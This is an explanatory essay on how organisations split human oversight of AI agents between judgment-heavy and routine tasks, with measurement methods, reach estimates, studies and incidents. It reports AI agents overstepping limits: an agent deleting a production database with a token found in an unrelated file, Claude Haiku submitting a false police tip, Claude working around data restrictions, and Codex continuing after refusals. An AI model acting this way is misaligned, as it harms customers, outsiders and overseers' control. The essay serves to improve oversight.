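# Dividing oversight between judgment-heavy and routine work done by AI agents

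## What is being divided, and why routine work might be missed

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Companies use agents to draft documents, answer customers, keep calendars and move records between databases, and the agents work faster than people can review what they do. An organisation that runs agents has an oversight budget, meaning the human time and computing it can spend on checking them in a given period. Dividing oversight means deciding how much of that budget each task gets.

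A judgment-heavy task produces something a person reads and weighs, such as a legal draft, a strategy memo or a research conclusion. A routine task, such as scheduling, file transfer, record updates or access requests, is one an agent does often and by a settled pattern, and people seldom read the results. Supervisors have obvious reasons to look most closely at judgment-heavy work, but if they do, they might miss errors, deliberate harm and a slow accumulation of permissions in the routine work.

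### How an agent acts and how people oversee it

A language model on its own only produces output. To act, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an operation and its inputs. A call to update a customer's address, for example, would include the record number and the new address. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate the next call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the software that executes the call usually belongs to the organisation using the model. The organisation can therefore log or stop a request before it is carried out.

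A transcript is the full record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results as part of the transcript, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. A transcript may end with "your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database has no reservation. Someone who reads only the agent's final message hasn't checked the outcome or most of the transcript.

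Transcripts are also long. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and the log ran to 7,230 words.

People can step in at three moments. Before an action, a person approves or refuses it. During a run, someone watches and can pause or redirect the agent. Afterwards, someone reviews the result, the transcript or both. Passi and Singh instead count approval points as monitoring, and treat the limits and instructions that a user sets in advance as a separate practice, steering. Timing matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent has already acted by the time it asks, the person has only been notified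 and has no control over the action.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible to approve every action in advance once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends a mixture of checkpoints, monitoring and review in batches, matched to the risk and reversibility of each action. Live monitoring seems to be rare in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at a single technology company. Most seldom watched an agent at work. They talked most about reviewing the finished product, often by checking test results or the agent's own plan instead of reading the code.

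### One day of an office agent

Take an invented but ordinary case: an agent that works for the operations team of a company with several thousand customers.

In the morning the operations manager asks the agent whether to renew a supplier's contract. The agent reads the old contract and the new terms and writes a three-page memo. The manager reads the memo twice and passes it to the company's lawyer, who objects to a sentence about liability. Around noon a director's flight is late, so the agent moves six meetings. Later it syncs the customer table by copying new and changed rows (names, addresses, bank details, contract status) from the sales database to the billing database, and reports that it updated 412 rows without errors. Towards evening its access token is about to expire, so the agent requests and receives a new one. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to prove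 it may use a system, and it comes with a set of permissions and an expiry date.

Two people read the memo closely. Nobody reviewed the calendar changes, but a wrong time would annoy somebody within hours, so mistakes there would be noticed anyway. At most one person glanced at the line about 412 rows. The token renewal left an entry in a log that nobody opens.

Real offices may differ, but the pattern fits what people who use agents report. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and are much less sure about data use and other background activity.

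### Salience, reach and likelihood

Three properties of a task are easy to run together here. Salience is how strongly a task draws a supervisor's attention, whatever harm it could do. Reach is the most harm it could do with the access it has, counting everything that depends on its result. Likelihood of failure is how often it goes wrong. For the office agent they might look like this:

| Task | Salience | Reach | Likelihood of a fault |
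|---|---|---|---|
| Contract memo | High: someone asked for it and is waiting | One contract, perhaps a large one | High, though most flaws are small |
| Moving meetings | Moderate | A few wasted hours | Low |
| Customer table | Low | Every invoice and letter that draws on the table | Low on any one day |
| Access token | Close to none | Everything the new token opens | Low |

The token is much easier to overlook than the memo, but it may well have greater reach. The example of the meetings shows that it would also be a mistake to treat all routine work as dangerous.

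Routine tasks repeat, so even a small chance of error per run adds up. Suppose the table sync runs once each working day, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong each time. Over 250 working days, the chance of at least one bad sync is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. A supervisor who thinks of the task as nearly faultless, as it is on any single day, would underestimate the risk over a year.

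### Three kinds of harm

Accidental failure is harm from a mistake or misreading, with no intent to cause or hide it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that agents working under less oversight have more room to misread what their users want. Such failures can occur in the most routine part of a job. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on analysing fruit-fly movement, where a researcher described a recurring fault. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. The office agent could make a similar mistake in the billing database, putting each customer's bank details one row down.

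Sabotage is deliberate action by an agent or a person against the interests of those they work for. In the office, the agent or an employee who writes its instructions might alter a single account number among the 412 rows. The evidence will not always show whether an act was sabotage or overeagerness. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

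Standing authority is access, permissions or control over others' work that lasts after the task that needed it. It can build up without anyone making a mistake or meaning harm. Suppose the office agent was given permission to delete rows for a clean-up in March, and every renewal since has included that permission. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the agent can now delete rows during every later task, including tasks that somebody once judged safe. People can also extend access out of habit. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry more than a considered wish to grant the same access again, while some coding tools let one click cover a whole session or longer.

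### Three claims to test

The worry about routine work is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Supervisors' attention follows salience more than reach.
2. Routine tasks can do serious harm.
3. Faults in routine work last longer than faults elsewhere, or misconduct moves into routine work when supervisors watch other work.

The early evidence on attention is mixed. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others, so their reported attention rises with an action's reach. But 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time, mainly through familiarity, which routine work produces. People were reporting on their own diligence, so the true decline is probably larger. Anthropic's measurements of its customers' traffic fit less well with the claim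 that routine work gets less attention: some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. But simple tasks aren't necessarily routine. Anthropic's example of a simple task is editing a line of code, which a developer may well be watching, and its method tends to overcount human involvement.

Whether routine tasks can do serious harm depends on what they can change, and past incidents are the best guide to that.

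The claim that faults last or move needs two different tests. Testing whether faults last requires measuring the time between a fault and its discovery. There is reason to expect long delays when a fault has no obvious signs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on several tasks, and their success at finding silent defects varied widely while their confidence stayed level. These people were looking for defects, so delays may be longer where nobody is looking. Displacement, the movement of misconduct from a closely checked activity to a less checked one, requires someone or something that responds to being watched. Mistakes do not, so displacement is a concern about sabotage rather than accidents. It can be tested by tightening checks on one activity and counting misconduct in related activities.

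If routine tasks cannot do much harm, ignoring them is a sensible way to save effort. If they can, but customer complaints reveal the faults within a day, a modest repair budget may be enough. A real change in how an organisation divides its oversight needs support for all three claims, or at least for the second claim and one half of the third.

Three fields have worked on parts of this problem. Auditing offers methods for examining a few records out of very many and saying, with a stated level of confidence, how bad the rest could be. Insider-threat research studies people who misuse access their employer gave them for good reasons, and its case histories show which duties they exploited, how long they went on, and who noticed. AI oversight research includes direct observation of agents and the people who supervise them, along with tests of automated monitors, which are programs that read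 agents' actions and flag or block some of them. None of these fields fully covers this question. Auditing methods were developed for human bookkeeping, insider cases involve human motives such as debt and resentment, and the studies of people overseeing agents come mostly from software development, where users can test the product by running it.

### The case for watching judgment-heavy work

There is a good argument that supervisors already divide their attention about right. They read contract memos closely because contracts bind a company for years, and a careful reading is the last safeguard before someone signs. Part of the reason some work gets more attention is that similar work has hurt the organisation before. Most routine actions look harmless. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting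 reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Routine work is also the easiest to check by machine. A table sync has a right answer, and a short script can compare the two databases row by row every night. Anthropic's guide to testing agents describes checks by code as fast, cheap and reproducible, and human checks as slow and expensive. A script can't determine whether the liability clause is a good bargain. On this view, people should spend their time on the memo, where machines are weakest.

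Asking people to review everything could make all of their reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that routine work should proceed on its own within declared limits, because reviewers who face too many requests, or have too little time for each, review badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the same "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), though they want more support for human overseers, not less oversight. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. If the lawyer who reviews an organisation's contracts must also approve token renewals, the lawyer may start to skim the contracts.

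European law takes a similar approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the EU's AI Act allows a system in a sensitive field such as hiring to avoid the high-risk class if its maker intends it for "a narrow procedural task" and it does not profile people. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives examples such as turning unstructured data into structured data and finding duplicate applications. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines apply the exemption strictly and assess a system of cooperating agents as a whole.

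Most of this case is sound, and any better division of oversight has to keep the sound parts, but it has four weaknesses. Anthropic scored tool calls one at a time and could not see how they combine, so a renewal that carries old permissions forward would look as trivial as a meeting reminder. The legal test depends mainly on whether a system influences a decision, and none of the exemption's four conditions mentions what the system has access to. Automated checks protect only the organisations that have written them, and only against the faults their writers thought of. For example, a script that counts rows will pass a table in which every bank account has shifted by one row. Finally, the advice to let routine work run within declared limits assumes that those limits stay fixed, but routine tasks such as renewing a token or granting access can change them.

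## Find out where attention goes now

An organisation can use its own records to check the first claim, that attention follows salience more than reach. For each kind of task its agents do, it needs four figures covering the same period: the number of tasks, the share people approved beforehand, the share people read afterwards, and the time people spent on each task they examined. The two shares together give coverage, the share of tasks of that kind that somebody examined, counting a task only once if it was both approved and read.

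### Counting coverage

The log of tool calls is a better starting point than a list of projects, because the organisation can use it to sort tasks by what they change. A label such as "admin" would group moving a meeting with renewing a token. The organisation should count finished tasks rather than calls, because a memo may take sixty calls to write and a token renewal takes one. A month is a sensible minimum period to cover, since some transfers run only when the books close each month.

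Only approvals of a particular action should count, because if someone clicks once to allow every file operation in a session, the log may list hundreds of permitted actions that nobody looked at. Reading is harder to trace. Document systems and log viewers often record who opened what, and where they don't, the organisation can pick a few dozen finished tasks of each kind and ask the people responsible what they read. Time per task is the least reliable figure, because a file can stay open when nobody is reading it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, suggest using transcripts to measure how often and for how long people inspect agents' output, but nobody has piloted most of the measures they propose.

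An invented month for the office agent might look like this:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Approved beforehand | Read afterwards | Time per examined task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract memos | 12 | 0% | 100% | 25 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Moved meetings | 240 | 0% | 10% | 30 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Customer table syncs | 20 | 0% | 10% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Token renewals | 60 | 10% | 0% | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

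Memos make up under 4% of the tasks but take about 94% of the review time. That alone isn't a mistake, because three pages of argument take longer to read than a line in a log. The last row is more worrying because people spent two minutes in a month on the task that can give access to the most systems, and nobody checked afterwards what the new tokens allowed. Testing the claim about salience with this table also requires an estimate of reach for each row.

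A coverage figure is also only an upper limit on how much people have examined. Someone opened two of the twenty syncs, which gives 10%. But if each sync changed 412 rows and the reader looked at ten rows in each one they opened, people saw 20 rows out of 8,240, or about 0.2%. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imagined research team, whose software tests many versions of an AI model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Colleagues have reviewed every change to the code, at normal speed. When an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team leader answers that the software excludes it. It actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, and nobody can say whether an incomplete run has ever won.

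### How people supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence on actual practice comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. This sample covers many uses, but Anthropic had to analyze each call separately, without the rest of its session. The other came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

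New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn runs from the user's prompt until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

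That is plausible, and among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December even as their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just come from people changing that setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

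People's reasons for interrupting Claude were mostly not about preventing harm either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came when users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Corrections are real oversight, but none of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous or unauthorised action. Interrupting also requires someone to be there, so nobody will interrupt a table sync that runs at two in the morning.

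Claude Code directs some of its users' attention by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested missing credentials, tokens or access. So users get more questions that call for judgment than requests for access. Claude Code would not ask them about a token renewal that succeeds without help.

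Much routine work scored low for risk in the study. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, on the same 1-to-10 scales as the meeting reminders mentioned earlier. Watching email for urgent messages averaged 7.5 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records is arguably routine too, yet it averaged 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy. If these examples are typical, agents get closer direction where routine work is more dangerous, which counts against the first claim. But the examples come from a short list of extremes, and the autonomy score measures whether an agent appears to follow explicit instructions, not whether anyone reads the result.

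Anthropic also estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, like the study's other counts of human involvement.

The study provides little evidence about routine work in particular. Anthropic scored complexity, risk and autonomy, and none of these separates work that people read from work that they don't. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic also left out clusters of actions that only a few customers performed, so one company's unusual payroll transfer would not appear, however much damage it could do. Customers may also check results later in their own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

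A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring what people attend to within a session. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when it counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

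This is some of the better support for the first claim, since a mistaken command can do as much damage as a mistaken plan. But users who leave a decision to an agent may still read the result afterwards. The less visible work is also growing in the same data. Sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of the total. Anthropic excluded runs without a user present, which it calls a substantial share of activity. Those runs would normally include nightly transfers and scheduled updates.

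### Review in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of who reviewed what. A contributor proposes a code change as a pull request, others may review it and comment on particular lines, and someone then merges it into the project. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They identified AI use from traces that coding tools leave behind, such as a signature in the commit message, so the group without detected AI use includes some AI-written code. They also separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

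| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People still reviewed about four in five ordinary pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but their monthly figures are also consistent with a smaller decline. For pull requests without detected AI use, multiplying the comment rate by the amount of reviewed code gives roughly 17,000 comments in January 2024 and 29,000 in June 2026. The reviewed code grew much faster, from 4.1 million lines to 15.9 million, partly because the sample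 included more projects. Comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. The pull requests themselves had become longer, and the line counts include generated files that reviewers could reasonably skip. Reviewers were probably stretched, but the drop in comments per line doesn't show that they had become half as careful.

The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes is also less certain than it looks. The median gap was about eight percentage points, but it disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of regular contributors instead of number of pull requests. A few very busy projects with light review could account for most of the gap.

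The high-volume accounts are the closest thing in this data to routine work. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their submissions that people reviewed fell steeply. Much of that fall seems to come from projects that entered the data later, because in projects active throughout, the review rate for these accounts was about the same in June 2026 as in January 2024. In those established projects, people reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' merged changes in June 2026, against 82% of other changes without detected AI use. A somewhat smaller gap already existed in early 2024, before coding agents were common.

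That gap is consistent with the worry about routine work, but it may also reflect good management. Bodkin and colleagues did not classify what the accounts submitted. Thousands of automatic version-number updates need less review than a new security feature, and automated tests may cover them well. But a 20% review rate would be alarming if one of the accounts was changing who can publish a release.

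### Rules that steer attention away

Some of the division comes from rules instead of habit. Rules that sort tasks by how much they affect or how easily they can be undone would send reviewers to dangerous routine work, but rules that sort by a task's name might steer them away from it.

The advice mentioned earlier is right to match checkpoints, monitoring and batch review to the risk and reversibility of each action, but rating one action at a time can understate the risk. The office manager can revoke a token within a minute, so renewing it looks reversible, but a deletion that the agent makes with the token may not be. Whoever rates the renewal also has to consider what the agent could do with the token.

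*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The tier affects how easily an action can be reversed, because a company can restore its own database but can't make a stranger's agent return a payment. The tiers don't help to divide review within one company, where the contract memo, the table sync and the token renewal may all fall in the first tier.

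Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode in which an automated monitor reviews some of the agent's actions. Commands on an approved list skip the monitor, and so do commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can touch. The monitor therefore runs mostly on actions that need judgment in context. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Sandboxed commands skip review because their reach is limited, but commands on the approved list skip it by name, so an entry for copying files could cover both a lunch menu and a table of bank details.

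#### The EU's exemption for procedural tasks

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so leaving that class removes a legal reason to watch a system. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some in hiring and biometrics. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission publishes in full, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The exemption applies if the system's maker intends it to do any one of four things:

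- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed uses

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets any of the four conditions for the exemption. A program that files job applications by date might qualify for the exemption, but one that also predicts each applicant's reliability would not.

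According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exempt a component of a larger high-risk system from the high-risk class only if the component is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the class.

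Article 6(3) sorts mainly by field of use and intended purpose, which is close to sorting by name. Influence on decisions only partly measures harm because it leaves out damage that involves no decision, such as a wrong bank account in a payment file. The four conditions don't include reversibility. The office agent's table sync wouldn't need the exemption, however wide its reach, because updating customer billing records isn't a listed use.

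The law can't explain how people supervised agents in 2025 and 2026, since the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

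A maker that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The EU shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept all three duties. An organisation could usefully keep a similar register of the routine tasks it has decided not to review, with a reason for each.

### How far attention follows salience

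There is fairly good evidence that people examine each action less as volume and familiarity grow, but weaker evidence that they neglect dangerous routine work in favour of visible work. The split between planning and execution decisions and the low review rate for high-volume accounts support the second claim. The medical-records example and the extra care over powerful permissions that practitioners reported to Salerno and colleagues count against it. Familiarity could also produce the same pattern even if visibility had no effect.

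None of these studies compares attention with reach for the same set of tasks. Anthropic could come close, because it has estimated both risk and human involvement for individual tool calls. It would be the first direct support for the claim if involvement stayed flat as risk rose in routine clusters, but would count against the claim if involvement rose as steeply there as elsewhere. Even then, the scores would reflect what Claude could infer from a single call, and much of a routine task's reach depends on what other systems later do with its result.

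## List what each routine task can change

Review figures show where people look. To tell whether those are the right places, an organisation also has to estimate each task's reach, the most harm it could do. A rough estimate needs five facts about each kind of task:

- the credentials the agent holds, and any others it could find
- the records and systems it can alter with them
- whether someone can undo the change, by what route and for how long
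- the later work that relies on the result
- how long a fault would stay unseen

Whoever runs the affected system should supply these facts, since the person who asked for the task may see only a one-line notice that it finished. If an answer is unknown, it should be treated as a bad one until somebody checks.

First estimates of what a task can change tend to be too low. The agent's own token may open only one database, but if the agent can read the files on a laptop, it can also use any token saved there. A sync that changes 412 rows a night may have write access to the whole table. An administrator can restore yesterday's table but can't recall the payments that were sent from it this morning. To estimate how long an error would go unnoticed, it helps to ask who would notice it first and when that person next looks. Written instructions shouldn't lower the rating, because a task can still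 delete data if its token allows deletions, even when the prompt forbids them.

### Putting a figure on reach

The five facts feed into a simple sum:

reach ≈ I + (d × t) + C

Here, I is the immediate damage from the change, d is the damage per day while people and programs rely on a faulty result, and t is the number of days before someone notices. C is the cost of repair, or the full value of the loss if repair is impossible. The credentials and permissions determine which faults are possible. It is worth calculating the total for at least two faults per task, one obvious and one hard to notice, and keeping the larger total.

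Take the nightly customer sync from the invented office, and suppose the company pays 20 refunds a day, averaging $150, to the bank accounts in its billing database. If the sync deletes the whole table, billing stops, which costs $5,000 per eight-hour working day. Someone notices within an hour and an administrator restores last night's copy for $500, so the total is about $1,100. If the sync instead shifts every bank account down by one row, $3,000 a day goes to the wrong customers. The first customers complain after eight days, and correcting the errors takes $3,000 of staff time. If none of the money comes back, the total is $27,000, or 24 times the cost of the deletion, which is noticed much sooner.

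The same method gives very different answers for a calendar change and a permission update, here the renewal of the agent's access token:

| | Calendar change | Nightly customer sync | Token renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Edit rights on staff calendars | Write access to the billing database | The right to request tokens, plus everything the new token permits |
| What it can alter | Staff meetings | Every customer's name, address, bank details and contract status | The customer table and its backups |
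| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in a minute | The table yes, the refunds no | The token yes, deletions made with it no |
| What relies on it | The people invited | Refunds, invoices and letters | Every later task that uses the token |
| Time unseen | Half a day | Eight days | Until someone reviews the permissions or data disappears |
| Estimated reach | $350 | $27,000 | $210,000 |

The calendar figure assumes that a wrong time wastes half a day at $600 a day and costs $50 to fix. A task that grants access can do as much harm as the worst action the access allows, and more if the access outlasts the job. The token renewal changes one line in a list of permissions, which costs nothing by itself, but the new token can delete the customer table and its backups. Rebuilding 4,000 records at $40 each would cost $160,000, and ten working days without billing would add $50,000.

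These inputs are guesses, so the results belong in broad bands, such as under $1,000, $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000. In the example, doubling any single guess doesn't move any of the three tasks to a different band. Some harms, such as a leaked medical record or a false accusation, don't convert into money. For those, someone senior can describe the worst outcome in a sentence and choose a band directly.

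Worst-case estimates can become unrealistic, because people can imagine a way for any task to ruin the company. A workable limit is to count only what current permissions allow and to write the assumed chain of events next to the figure so that a colleague can dispute it. The figure doesn't measure likelihood. Nearly all token renewals are harmless, so the company should not expect to lose $210,000 on one.

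### Why task names mislead

"Scheduling" could mean moving a lunch or moving the nightly backup to an hour when the server is off, which nobody would notice until the company needed the backup. "Data entry" covers both correcting a street name and replacing a supplier's account number. Each changes one field, and they look much the same in a log.

A task's name can also make it sound riskier than it is. A job called "delete production files" may only delete temporary copies that the system recreates every morning.

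A task's rating depends on the systems around it, so even an exact description of the task isn't enough to rate it. The calendar change would rate far above $350 at a law firm whose calendar holds court deadlines, or in a building where the doors unlock for scheduled events. An organisation can therefore reuse another's list of questions, but it has to do its own ratings and rate a task again when a new program starts to use the result.

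### PocketOS, April 2026

Incidents are useful for checking whether the rating covers the right things. They show that routine work can cause harm, but not how often it does, because people write about the disasters and nobody publishes a matching count of the runs that went well.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file, which PocketOS had created to add and remove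 web domains without realising that it could also delete storage. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and within nine seconds it had deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By the next morning, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data.

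Rating this task by its name or environment would have put it near the bottom, but taking into account the token in the unrelated file would have put it near the top. Whether someone could undo the deletion also depended on the route. Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, but immediately carried out deletions requested through its programming interface, which agents and scripts normally use. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), Railway's staff explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced a 48-hour undo period for both routes.

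Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but according to Abdelwahab, customers could have chosen tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. As far as Abdelwahab describes them, those limits restrict where a token works but not which actions it can perform there. A token for managing domains in production might therefore still have been able to delete production storage. A rating should record both where a token works and which actions it can perform.

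Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is weak evidence, because a model's later explanation may not match what caused the action. Still, nothing suggests the agent tried to cause or hide harm, so the failure looks accidental. Its instructions had included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent quoted that rule in its explanation.

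### A false police tip, July 2026

Some tasks can do harm without any credentials. In July 2026 Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

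On 18 July, one of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website stored the tip but marked it as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip and found it only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

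Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It classes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and also describes cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of all the known cases to be minimal. That is fair for the tip, but it was lucky that the spam filter stopped it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness or questioned an innocent person.

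If the rating had counted only changes to the company's own databases, this task would have had a reach of zero. Its effects all fell on outsiders, and the sender had no obvious way to take the tip back. The rating should therefore include anything the agent can send, post or submit outside the organisation. The long delay is also easy to understand, since nobody needed the result of a practice task and so nobody would complain about it. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, which reduces the reach of every task in them.

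### Three older failures outside AI

Routine technical work caused large losses long before agents did it, and official inquiries and company reports give firmer figures for those cases.

In late July 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital was installing new code on eight servers that sent out stock orders. A technician missed one server, and no rule required a second person to check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes what followed. The new code reused a switch that had once started an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without stopping. Within 45 minutes Knight had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Because d was so high, the loss was ruinous even though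 t was very short. Engineers made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Before an organisation relies on a log or an automatic email to notice faults, it should check whether anyone opens it.

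In autumn 2020, Public Health England, then England's national public health agency, transferred positive Covid-19 results from laboratories into its central systems. It said that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures because some files had exceeded a maximum size. The BBC traced the limit to an old Excel format that holds 65,536 rows. Nothing stopped working, and the people who tested positive got their results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. They couldn't see that contact tracers also relied on the transfer, and the harm came from tracers receiving the cases late. The agency found the fault overnight on 2 October, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told parliament on 5 October that tracers had by then reached about half of the missing cases.

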